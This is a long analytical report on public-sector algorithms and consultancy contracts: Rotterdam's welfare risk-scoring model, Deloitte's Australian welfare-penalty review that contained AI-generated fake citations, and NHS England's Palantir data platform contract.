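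Language had a large effect under both methods. About 20 variables measured language in some way, so removing one would have left the others. One variable recorded language as a number, and the city could not say what the value 0 meant, though half the people in the data had it.

The model rated parents high-risk far more often than non-parents, mostly because of things that often accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship. Changing everyone's record to show one child raised the share of people rated high-risk only from 10 percent to about 11 percent, so deleting the field for children would barely have helped.

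The result for sex is less certain. Being a woman raised the score when nothing else changed. The model rated 11.3 percent of people high-risk when everyone was set to female and 9 percent when everyone was set to male. But it may not have flagged more women in practice. In artificial data that the journalists made as a check, men were slightly more likely to be high-risk until the journalists held everything else constant. In the 2017 pilot, women made up 44 percent of the high scorers and 53 percent of all recipients. The pilot used an earlier version of the model, so the balance may have changed from year to year.

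Small differences could still matter a great deal because the city used rank. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th (a higher number means more risk), and changed his attributes one at a time.

Woman instead of man: 16,815 + 4,542 = 21,357

Two children: 21,357 + 2,134 = 23,491

Single after a long relationship: 23,491 + 3,267 = 26,758

Trouble paying bills: 26,758 + 1,959 = 28,717

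The top tenth began at about 27,000, so this woman was now at risk of investigation, though no single step had put her there. The largest gap the journalists reported was between a migrant mother and a single Dutch man. The mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk.

Age had the strongest effect on scores, and the data on it were the poorest. The model gave young people higher scores after training on the records of only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have contained about 880.

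These comparisons do not prove that the model was wrong about any group. People with poor Dutch may make more mistakes on forms, and the city's definition counted those mistakes as unlawful. If so, a more accurate model would have led the city to investigate even more people who mainly needed help with the forms.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues on an independent committee accept profiling under strict conditions, and would allow more of it if the city used re-examination to help people correct errors. They would permit age and missed appointments as criteria, but not literacy, sex, district or number of children. They also judge Rotterdam's method too complex to explain to the people it selected.

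The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found that it did 50 percent better than random selection. About 21 percent of people chosen at random had some irregularity. If the model raised that by half, 1,000 checks would find 315 cases instead of 210, and the other 685 checks would find nothing. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems slightly too harsh given that improvement.

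### The follow-up audit

The city started to reorganise soon after the first audit. In July 2021 it proposed hiring an algorithm expert, giving its privacy officer more tasks and setting up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). The council adopted a first set of governance rules in 2022. In a later internal evaluation, the city found that its public register of algorithms still needed better entries and that it did not yet have a clear enough view of how it re-evaluated systems in use.

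The Rekenkamer returned to the subject at the council's request and published *Kleur bekennen* ("show your colours") in May 2024. According to Gemeente.nu, this report was considerably milder. Rotterdam now had a procedure for judging algorithms before it used them. By mid-September its register listed 8 high-risk and 12 low-risk algorithms, but the auditors had identified more than 60 that might be risky. They called internal oversight weak. The city had also not kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

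Their main criticism was that officials were deciding which risks were acceptable. Marjolein van Asselt, the director of the Rekenkamer, told the council that this was a political choice and that politicians should set the limits. The council pressed the responsible alderman for a plan. In an April 2025 paper, Gemeente Rotterdam noted that Amsterdam and Utrecht had their own lists of values for digital technology, and said that Rotterdam follows the national government's code. In a later framework, it asks the council itself to adopt the rules for AI and algorithms. This formally answers the criticism, but a council can approve a framework without debating any particular system.

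### Whether the consultancy drained the city's skill

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that heavy use of consultancies weakens governments. People learn by doing the work, so a government that keeps paying others to do it loses the ability to do it itself, and eventually to judge whether others have done it well. It then has to hire consultants again.

Parts of the Rotterdam case fit this argument. The city's own computers could not run the analysis, so the project rented a server through Accenture's cloud platform. Accenture promoted the system to other cities as an example and left the project before anyone had measured the system's effects on different groups. Three years later, nobody at the city had overall responsibility for the system, and the city had not used its own bias-detection code, although it told WIRED that it had run similar tests.

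Rotterdam was already short of skills before Accenture arrived. The project team found that the welfare department's data, which its management reports also relied on, had no documentation, and that nobody knew how the data sets had been created, so city staff rebuilt the data supply. The project also left them with reusable code and a manual, and they retrained the model for years without the firm. Mazzucato and Collington themselves want contracts to include learning for public staff, which was an explicit aim of Rotterdam's project. The city probably ended up with more technical skill than it had in 2016.

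However, the lessons were narrow. Staff learned to find more unlawful payments per hundred checks because the project measured success that way. They apparently did not learn to ask who bore the burden of the checks, or to stop the model when the answer was bad. A consultancy can shape a client's skills in this way without reducing them. The city shares the blame because it accepted that measure and could have changed it at any time after 2018.

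The project team itself described the unrepresentative data and the danger of a self-reinforcing model in 2018. Outsiders later supplied the measurements by group and brought public attention to the faults. The Rekenkamer found in 2021 that nobody at the city had the job of acting on the team's warnings. The same gap could have existed if the city had built the model entirely with its own staff.

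Rotterdam's case alone can't settle a claim about a whole industry. The city also used Accenture for a limited project that ended, while *The Big Con* is mostly about governments that depend on consultancies for years. Michigan and Tennessee are closer to that pattern.

### What ownership made possible

The journalists could test the model only because the city had the file. If Accenture had kept the file and sold Rotterdam the scores, the city might have had only lists of names to release, and the firm could have claimed the model as a trade secret. The journalists could calculate how many places a man would move up the list if he were a woman, whereas nobody in court in the Wisconsin sentencing case could establish how the vendor's software used gender.

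Ownership also made it easier for the city to stop using the model, because it did not have to end a contract, pay for a change order or persuade a supplier that the model had a defect. The city had been just as free to stop earlier, though, and still took years to do so.

Owning the model did not by itself make Rotterdam open about it. The journalists obtained the material they used only after nearly two years, the threat of a lawsuit and a clerical mistake. Rotterdam also owned the records of the investigations' outcomes, which would have shown whether the model made more errors for some groups than for others, but it refused to release them.

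## Deloitte's review of automated welfare penalties in Australia

An Australian government department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the software it used to penalise jobseekers. The review found that the software conflicted with the law it was supposed to apply. But Deloitte's report also cited publications that do not exist and attributed words to a judge who never wrote them.

### How the penalties work

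Australians on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of penalty rules that software applies mostly automatically. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs the software. Private firms called providers help people look for work and record who has missed a task.

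Penalties build up in steps, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). Missing a task can suspend a person's payment until they get back in touch. If they had no valid reason, they also receive a demerit point, which lasts six months. After three points they must have an interview about whether they can manage the tasks, and after five, a fuller assessment. If their tasks stay the same after both and they miss more, they start to lose money.

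For someone receiving A$800 a fortnight, the first failure costs one week's payment, A$400, and the second costs two weeks', A$800. The third cancels the benefit and bars the person from it for four weeks, which costs at least A$1,600. Three missed appointments at that stage therefore cost at least A$2,800, and the person has to reapply.

About 641,000 people a month had to meet these requirements in late 2024. Over that quarter, roughly 30 percent of cases had a payment suspended.

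### Robodebt and the report PwC never finished

Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, harmed welfare recipients on a much larger scale. The government spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights, much as Michigan did with quarterly wages, and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had reported. In November 2019 the government agreed to Federal Court orders in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, and accepted that her debt was invalid. Overall, it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

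A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It described how the department in charge had hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to review the scheme for close to A$1 million. PwC drafted a report but never delivered a final one, and the department paid anyway. Robodebt continued for more than two years afterwards.

The Deloitte contract avoided that particular failure, because the last payment depended on a finished report, and the department published it.

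### Why the department wanted an outside opinion

Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cutting off payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the software had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 (Michael West Media, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, 2026).

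On 27 November 2024, department staff told the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about possibly unlawful cancellations, according to the Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The department's statement of work for the review is dated 28 November. The department engaged Deloitte on 23 December to advise on whether the system was operating as intended.

### What Deloitte found in the software

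Deloitte looked for traceability, a record linking each rule in the code to the law or policy behind it, and found none. The law requires the department's secretary, or an official acting for the secretary, to make an active decision before certain penalties apply, considering questions such as whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for such a decision.

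The department had already published three incidents, which it called IT defects.

| Found | What went wrong | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two faults, present since 2018, applied demerits, suspensions and cancellations without legal grounds | 1,165 |
| February 2024 | A repair to those faults introduced a new one, which imposed more wrong penalties | 73 |
| May 2024 | People moved on to penalties while still waiting for an assessment | 88 |

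Deloitte objected to the word "defect". In two of the three incidents, the code did what its designers had intended in 2018, but they had misread the rules. Like Michigan's MiDAS, the software would have passed a test against its specification.

The February 2024 fault had a different cause. Staff had been adding special cases directly to the code instead of changing the central set of rules, partly because the department had no dedicated maintenance budget. Thousands of lines of code repeated or contradicted one another, and any repair could break something else.

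Ownership did not give the department full control either. In September 2024 an official ordered a stop to cancelling the payments of people who had failed to get back in touch within four weeks. The software cancelled another 45 people's payments on those grounds before the end of the year. The department blamed errors in its internal processes.

Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the software, the business rules or the department's oversight of them. It urged the department to make sure that cancellations paused by an official did not reach the computers of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. It did not recommend suspending the whole scheme.

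### Invented sources

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the longer Final Report, dated 4 July 2025. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge came across a book supposedly by his university colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of it and thought the title preposterous. He contacted the media, and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* put his findings to Deloitte and the department.

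The invented book appeared in six footnotes. Another footnote cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not exist, and several gave the wrong title for a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney. Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list.

Five days later the newspaper asked about the Amato case. The report quoted "Justice Davis", a misspelling of Davies, on a decision-maker's duty to be satisfied that a debt is owed. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order, which do not exist. In three places it also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration dispute. Deloitte's first assurance was wrong, because this summary of the case was in the body of the report.

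Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that it checked the Final Report's references after the newspaper's questions. The department marked about 46 of the roughly 140 entries for review. Many had only a wrong date or a misspelt name, but staff could not find others.

The department had looked at the footnotes once before. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers, but nobody had checked whether the books and articles existed.

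### The AI use the department approved and the use it did not

The two sides discussed AI during the project, and Deloitte (2025) described the arrangements in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September.

| Task | Tool | Did the client agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the penalty system's code | A ChatGPT-based tool on the client's own cloud account | Yes, after assessing a written proposal |
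| Completing and formatting citations | MyAssist, Deloitte's internal AI tool, and ChatGPT | No |
| Shortening a summary of the Amato case | MyAssist and ChatGPT | No |

Staff gave the tools a source list and draft references and asked them to complete the references in a set style. This probably explains the Carney error. The false reference has the right author, journal, volume and year, so a model may have had everything but the title and supplied a plausible one. It explains the Adams error less well, because the only replacement Deloitte could offer was a paper of hers on a different subject, in a different journal. Shortening a summary should not add a quotation either, and Deloitte did not make clear in its letter whether the invented words were already in the summary or the model added them.

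Deloitte said its whole team had received training in responsible AI use, including the need to check outputs against sources. A review had caught some errors and missed others.

Deloitte also told Finance that its client, the employment department, knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, denied this on 8 September in a letter that the department later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). She wrote that Deloitte had apologised at once but had never attributed the errors to AI. Deloitte withdrew the claim four days later, according to *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, HRD's trade-press account of the letters.

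Deloitte delivered corrected documents on 26 September. It added the approved code tool to the description of its methods but left out the tools used on the citations, so readers would learn only about the AI use that had caused no known problems.

### Who could act under the contract

Federal departments must buy most consultancy through the Management Advisory Services Panel, a framework agreement explained in the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel User Guide* (2025). Finance signs a head agreement with each firm, and departments place orders under it. Under this arrangement, the employment department could ask Deloitte for its money back, and Finance could suspend the firm from the panel, which would cut it off from much of its federal advisory work.

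Since May 2023, standard federal contracts have required suppliers to report any "Significant Event". According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a brief for a parliamentary hearing, these events cover adverse findings by legal or professional bodies and other matters that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte told Finance that neither the errors nor the newspaper story met its agreement's threshold of a "material adverse impact" on listed matters.

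Deloitte's position is hard to accept, because six days later Rishniw wrote that the errors created reputational risk for her department as well as for Deloitte. Deloitte could argue that the harm was not "material", but its letter gave no reasons. The supplier also makes the first judgement about whether to report, as contractors do under GSA's 72-hour rule. In this case, Finance raised the matter with Deloitte only after the newspaper published.

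There appears to be no public record of what Finance decided. Its February 2026 brief names several suppliers with integrity problems but does not mention the welfare review. The brief does show that Finance had suspended the research company McNair from the panel for about a year, until September 2025, over the conduct of one employee. Deloitte still held several large federal contracts in the second half of 2025, including one for A$9.1 million to advise Finance on property. Finance also gives the Senate a list of consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, with any breaches of its supplier code, but the welfare review was too small to be included.

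### The refund

Rishniw asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because the payment had depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid the money. The refund was about 22 percent of the price, which left Deloitte with roughly A$342,000. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to refund the full price.

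On 14 October Joanne Gorton, chief executive of Deloitte Australia, apologised to the department's secretary and accepted that the firm had not followed its review and oversight processes for the report (Deloitte, 2025).

A partial refund fits the contract, since the code analysis was useful to the department, but it works less well as a deterrent. If checking one reference takes ten minutes, checking 140 takes about 23 hours and costs A$7,000 at A$300 an hour. The refund was about 14 times that amount. A firm that weighed only the cost of checking against the refund would skip the check if it thought its chance of being caught was below one in 14. Bad publicity adds to the deterrent, but only for reports that somebody reads closely.

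### Whether the findings survived

Deloitte says none of its corrections affected its findings or recommendations. This is probably right for the main finding, which Deloitte drew from code, internal documents and staff interviews that did not depend on academic citations. The Ombudsman independently found unlawful automatic cancellations, and the department had paused several penalties before Deloitte reported.

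Outsiders cannot check the code analysis because the evidence is in files that the department has not published. Deloitte's admission that its reviewers had missed some errors also covered the code tool's output, so that output may contain mistakes.

The parts that rested on legal and academic writing are weaker. Rudge objected that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with several real ones, which suggests that the original claims never came from a source. The Adams footnote supports him, because Deloitte replaced the reference there with a paper about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office and an article by other people on regulation.

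Deloitte's case against suspending the whole scheme is also weak. It calculated an error rate below 0.01 percent by comparing the 1,326 people affected by the three incidents with more than 640,000 cases a month over five years. It then contrasted this rate with human error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent in manual data processing.

640,000 × 60 months = 38.4 million

1,326 ÷ 38.4 million = 0.0035%

The 38.4 million includes every month in which a person met every requirement and the software had nothing to penalise. A jobseeker would want to know what share of penalties were wrong. In the last quarter of 2024, the department's data showed 45 cancellations, all of them mistakes. That quarter is an extreme case, since the department had ordered a stop to cancellations, but it shows how much the error rate depends on the denominator. The 1,326 also includes only people the department had identified,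 and Deloitte had no access to live data to look for more.

One of the sources for the comparison with human error was cited incorrectly. The department's check had found the authors' names wrong and linked to the real paper, "The 'now' economy and the traditional accounting reporting model". In the corrected Statement, Deloitte fixed the names but kept a title that differs from the paper's. The Statement also still reports about 194,670 suspensions in the quarter, "on average, 48,667 per month", which is the total divided by four instead of three. The monthly average should be about 64,890.

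These are small errors in a document that Deloitte had just reviewed under the direction of its chief risk officer. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the Final Report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026).

The review also had a narrow scope. Providers start most penalties, but the Antipoverty Centre complains in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government's wilful negligence* that Deloitte did not properly examine how inconsistently they use suspensions, because the terms of the review excluded it.

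### Why an outsider noticed first

Deloitte's trained staff, its reviewers and the officials who clicked on the links all missed the invented book. Rudge caught it because he knew the supposed author's work. A reader without that knowledge would have seen a normal-looking reference that named a real legal publisher.

He could do so only because the department had published the report. The public later learned about the AI tools, and about Deloitte's false statement to Finance, from letters released under freedom-of-information law. Each discovery depended on someone outside the contract having access to the documents. By contrast, no outsider read PwC's draft on Robodebt while the scheme was running.

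### New rules on consultants' use of AI

By November 2025 the Department of Finance had changed the panel's standard forms. A department must now say whether it allows AI. If it does, bidders must describe which systems they will use, how, and with what safeguards. Once hired, they may use only approved systems and must check the outputs and keep detailed records, according to a Finance notice. The panel's user guide warns officials that excluding AI could make the work slower and more expensive.

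The Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that new clauses under the government's AI plan for the public service will make consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not AI helped produce it. These clauses cover consultants' own use of AI, whereas Australia's model clauses mainly cover AI systems that an agency buys.

Under the new forms, Deloitte's use of ChatGPT on the citations would have broken its contract as well as its internal policy, which would make it easier to recover money. The rules would do less to reveal such use, because the consultant keeps the records and the client has to ask for them. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI vendors and consultants*, advises clients to assume that any contractor will use generative AI somewhere. A department that took his advice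 would test the product itself, for example by checking 20 references chosen at random. If a third of all the references were faulty, as in the Final Report, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

A similar problem arose with a health workforce plan that Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The provincial government paid nearly C$1.6 million for the plan and released it in May 2025. That November, *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that it contained at least four citations to research that did not appear to exist. Deloitte said that it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the report, and it stood by the recommendations.

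In Canada, a journalist again found the errors after publication, and the firm again defended its conclusions. The references may have mattered more there, because some of them supported claims about whether particular ways of recruiting staff were worth the money, and those claims may have no other support. In the Australian report, the finding about software code did not depend on the source for a general remark about the rule of law.

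### The penalties start again

The department acted on Deloitte's main findings despite the errors in the report's footnotes. It took the system offline for several months in 2026 and restarted part of it on 26 October. Information on the status of the paused penalties comes from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

| Penalty | Paused on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
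| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancellation after leaving or losing a job through one's own conduct | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Reduction for repeated failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Cancellation for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Paused |

Suspensions for refusing work also resumed in October. The department first cleared every recorded failure and lifted all active suspensions. It corrected how the software calculates the four weeks and rewrote the notices. Provider staff must now complete training before they can use the penalty functions. Before suspending a payment, they must declare that they are satisfied the person refused work.

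The declaration adds a person to the process, but that person works for the firm reporting the failure. Michigan's investigators let many unsound fraud findings through, so a human step alone is not much protection. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) opposes the restart.

The department's secretary, Simon Duggan, gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for bringing back the remaining penalties (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). He has promised that a person will take part in key decisions where the law requires it. Since October the department has been inviting people whose payments it may have wrongly cancelled to claim compensation, which the public will pay.

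The 2022 law also required the secretary to set a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for using technology in these decisions. The Ombudsman had to recommend that the department comply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it consulted on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses. The first penalties therefore resumed before the safeguards were final.

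## NHS England's data platform contract with Palantir

NHS England, the public body responsible for the health service in England, rents its main data platform from Palantir, whereas Rotterdam and the Australian employment department themselves ran the software they had to switch off. Two committees of MPs asked ministers to end the Palantir contract when its first term finishes in early 2027. In November 2026 ministers chose to keep it until March 2029.

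English hospitals keep patient records, theatre bookings and waiting lists in separate systems that often can't exchange data. The Federated Data Platform (FDP) connects to those systems and arranges their data in a common structure. Staff then build tools that use the data, such as a list of patients ready to go home. Each hospital trust, a public body that runs one or more hospitals, can have its own instance of the platform and decide who sees the data in it. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the platform is based on Foundry, an existing Palantir product, and the hospitals' own systems remain the primary clinical record.

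Most of this is ordinary data handling, but a component called the Artificial Intelligence Platform adds AI. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026), the health department says the platform is used to summarise information, reduce administrative time and help build the data pipelines. One tool helps write the discharge summary, which tells a patient's GP what happened in hospital. If a draft leaves out a changed dose and the doctor checking it doesn't notice, the GP may keep prescribing the old one. The department says the AI tools must meet clinical safety and information-governance requirements.

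### From emergency work to a seven-year contract

Palantir's work for the NHS began during the pandemic. *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* (Clark, 2026) reports that its Covid-era contracts were worth £60 million and were all awarded without competition. NHS England then kept the software running through short deals, paying £12 million for the six months to June 2023 (NHS England, *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services*, 2023) and £24.9 million for the following year (Contracts Finder, 2023).

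HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported that NHS England agreed the second deal without an open tender. The deal, titled "Palantir Foundry Transition & Exit Contract", was meant to support a safe move from the incumbent supplier to whichever firm won the FDP. Palantir was the incumbent and also won the FDP, so part of that £24.9 million paid for a transition in which the supplier did not change.

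The competition for the FDP drew seven offers. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* lists quality at 60 percent of the marks and social value at 10 percent, which leaves 30 percent for price. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) names Oracle and IBM among the losing bidders. The number of offers suggests that other companies thought they could do the work, but Palantir's software was already in place, and a rival probably had to allow for the cost and risk of replacing it.

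The November 2023 award was for up to £330 million over seven years, with at least £25.6 million in the first year. The Contracts Finder (2024) notice lists £182.2 million for the initial term, which leaves about £148 million for four optional years. If NHS England spent that evenly, two of those years would cost about £74 million, but the actual cost depends on how much hospitals use the platform.

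### The firms that help hospitals adopt it

Palantir is the prime contractor under NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), which describes a supply chain that can help with implementation, support and "adoption by users". A schedule to the agreement names as subcontractors three consultancies (PwC, Accenture and Carnall Farrar) and an NHS body, the NHS North of England Commissioning Support Unit. All four supply extra capacity for optional services, which NHS England can order on top of the core platform.

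These firms are therefore paid partly to promote the platform's use. This has a legitimate purpose, since an unused platform helps nobody and a hospital may need people on site to connect its systems and train its staff. But a consultancy that earns money from the rollout has little reason to tell a trust that its existing tool is better. The trust also has little reason to consider the cost, because NHS England pays the usage charges for every trust's instance.

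Trusts also face pressure from central government to join. In January 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament that the government had not formally mandated the platform, but that national planning guidance reinforced its role (Parallel Parliament, *NHS England*, 2026). The guidance sets a target of 2028/29 for every trust and every integrated care board, a regional body that plans and pays for care, to join the platform and start using its core products (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Unless ministers revise the target, the last trusts will join in the year the contract is due to end.

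The agreement controls subcontractors more tightly than most of the American contracts. Palantir needs written consent to appoint a subcontractor, and must normally impose its own duties on data protection, record-keeping and audits on them. NHS England can also enforce a subcontract as if it were Palantir, which largely avoids the problem of audit rights that bind only the prime contractor.

The contract has less effect on personal ties. Sam Brown, the health department's most senior civil servant, had worked for Carnall Farrar. *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir's role in the NHS* (Hoeksma, 2026) reports that she had to recuse herself from any future decision on Palantir. Recusing herself was the right response, but it meant she could not advise ministers on one of the department's most disputed contracts.

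### What the public could read

NHS England published the 586-page contract on 22 December 2023 with large parts blacked out, including most of the section on protecting personal data (Digital Health, *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract*, 2024). Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public-interest lawsuits, credits its legal action with forcing the government to reveal more (*WIN*, 2026).

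The personal-data clauses that NHS England blacked out turned out to be fairly ordinary. For example, Palantir must process data only as the NHS instructs and report a data loss within 24 hours. The clauses are not on the agreement's schedule of commercially sensitive information, which includes prices and Palantir's technical methods. NHS England has the final say on redactions, so it can't blame Palantir for them. It lost public trust by hiding terms that would mostly have reassured people.

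NHS England blacked out the whole schedule that describes Palantir's solution, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the 2023 purchase included the AI tools. It also removed the liability caps, but a visible sentence shows that "one hundred and fifty per cent" becomes 200 percent if Palantir abandons the contract or deliberately breaks a fundamental term. At least one cap is therefore probably 150 percent of some sum, perhaps a year's charges. The separate limit for lost or misused data is fully redacted, so patients can't find out how much Palantir would have to pay after a leak.

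### Control of the data and the software

| Matter | Main term in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Patient data | Palantir may use it only to provide the service, and may not build products from it |
| Identifying patients | Palantir may not try to, unless NHS England asks for this as part of the service |
| Copies | Palantir must supply data on request in any reasonable format, and deliver back-ups at least every six months |
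| Inspection | NHS England or its auditor may examine Palantir's data processing |
| Serious problems | NHS England can require an outside adviser to work alongside Palantir's staff, at the company's expense |
| Disputes | Palantir must keep the service running, unless NHS England leaves large undisputed bills unpaid |

These terms protect patient data strongly and don't let Palantir train a model on patient records. They put fewer limits on what Palantir can learn from running the platform, which is the problem Tillipman raised about the American clause. Palantir may collect statistics on how the NHS uses the platform, which can show it which features hospital managers use most, and may reuse techniques and know-how that its staff pick up during the work.

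In June 2026 the health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised because NHS England had given wrong information about access to the platform to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of patient data. She called it a documentation error that did not affect the platform's safeguards (Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). Her successor, James Frith, later told MPs that three Palantir engineers have administrator-level access for technical support and may not use the data for their own purposes (The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Somebody needs such access to maintain a system of this size, but NHS England should have described it correctly to the Guardian.

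The NHS owns less of what is developed on the platform than ministers have suggested. The government told Parliament in July 2025 that the NHS keeps the intellectual property in whatever it funds or develops on the platform, including data models (Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025)). Under the agreement, NHS England owns material classed as specific to the project, but Palantir or its licensors keep ownership of "specially written" software, which the NHS has a permanent free licence to use and modify. The subscription to Foundry itself lasts as long as the contract.

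A trust's analysts might build a tool that matches cancelled operations to patients who could come in at short notice. When the subscription ends, the trust keeps the data and the matching rules but has to rebuild the tool on other software. The MP Martin Wrigley argued in an April debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that the NHS would be left without software or intellectual property. He overstates what the NHS would formally lose, but he is nearly right that it would have no working software.

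Under the agreement, Palantir must give a replacement supplier a free licence to its "Supplier Software" if NHS England requests it, but the licence appears not to cover Foundry, the product on which everything else runs. The schedule's entry for Supplier Software is "None", and Foundry is listed under a separate heading for cloud software.

### A contract that ends unless somebody extends it

The Federated Data Platform (FDP) agreement has a first term of three years, which NHS England can extend by two years, then one, then one more. The contract ends unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice that it wants an extension. MPs and journalists spoke all year of "triggering the break clause", but with a break clause, the contract continues if the buyer does nothing.

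| How the contract can end | When | What NHS England pays because of it |
|---|---|---|
| The term runs out | At the end of the first term or of any extension | Outstanding charges, and any sums due for equipment and similar items |
| NHS England ends it for convenience | At any time | A termination payment set by a formula |
| Palantir commits a serious breach | After certain listed events | The same as when the term runs out |
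| NHS England rejects new platform terms | If talks fail after it objects to them | No termination payment |

A company has a much weaker legal claim when its contract reaches its end date than when the customer cuts it short. Hoeksma recalls that the government ended a Fujitsu health IT contract in 2008, fought the company until 2018 and had to pay it £700 million. A former official told him that attention had already shifted to leaving Palantir without provoking a judicial review. Palantir could still have challenged the fairness of the decision, and NHS England's own favourable figures for the platform would have helped its case, but a payout like Fujitsu's looks unlikely.

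The official notice gives the end of the first term as 15 February 2027, though NHS England's explainer gives it as March. If the February date is right, the last day to give notice was 17 November 2026. Ministers announced the extension on 16 November.

### Whether the platform helped patients

By June 2026, 168 trusts and 24 groups of integrated care boards had signed up to the platform, according to UK Parliament (2026). NHS England credits it with helping to remove more than 270,000 outdated or duplicate entries from waiting lists since April 2024, a claim quoted in Good Law Project's *The Shadow Contract Episode 4 Transcript* (2026), from a podcast critical of the programme. In July 2025 the authority that assesses major government projects rated the programme "Green", a rating only 14 percent of those projects achieved. The rating means that the programme is on track, but it provides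 little evidence about whether patients do better.

The best-known published benefit was that hospitals had treated 111,000 additional patients. The health committee complained that many of the published benefits came from comparing a hospital's performance before and after it adopted a tool. If a hospital did 1,000 operations a month before and 1,080 afterwards, this method credits the tool with all 80 extra operations. But if similar hospitals without the tool also rose from 1,000 to 1,060, the tool's contribution was closer to 20. Many English hospitals were trying to clear pandemic backlogs in these years, so some increase was likely anyway.

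NHS England admitted that its figures did not prove cause and effect. The Office for Statistics Regulation said on 3 July that it was reviewing the claims. Five days later Jim Mackey, the NHS chief executive, told MPs he had asked whether the assessments were "fully objective and would stand up if challenged".

Frith told MPs that the regulator found no defects serious enough for NHS England to withdraw the evidence. Good Law Project points out that the regulator called one figure misleading, and that Frith repeated that figure in the Commons in November. Both accounts can be accurate, because a figure that is acceptable beside a careful explanation can still mislead in a speech.

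Trusts can also sign up without using the platform. Freedom-of-information requests showed that 29 trusts supposedly benefiting from it had not used it, according to Good Law Project, equivalent to about one in six of the trusts that had signed up by June. The platform may still be very useful in the hospitals that rely on it, but nobody has yet measured this well. Imperial College has a £700,000 contract to do so, according to Stotles' *Palantir NHS contract*, and its work runs until 2029.

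### How ministers decided

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued against dependence on Palantir in *Rewiring the state* (2026), published on 3 June. It said that Palantir was far from the only company able to do this work, and wanted the government to leave the contract in February 2027 and either build a replacement or buy one from a British-owned company. The committee also asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Constantin (2026) reported in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* that the government confirmed within a week that it was reviewing the contract.

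The health committee's letter of 9 July put more weight on trust and on the disputed benefits. More than 100 NHS data analysts, who said they supported digital change in general, wrote to the committee to oppose the contract in its current form. Some critics distrust the company itself, objecting to its work for the Israeli military and the Trump administration and to its co-founder Peter Thiel's attacks on the NHS. Palantir's UK executive Louis Mosley replies that some of the opposition comes from dislike of the company's American leadership, not from the platform's performance. He also warned that ending the contract would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

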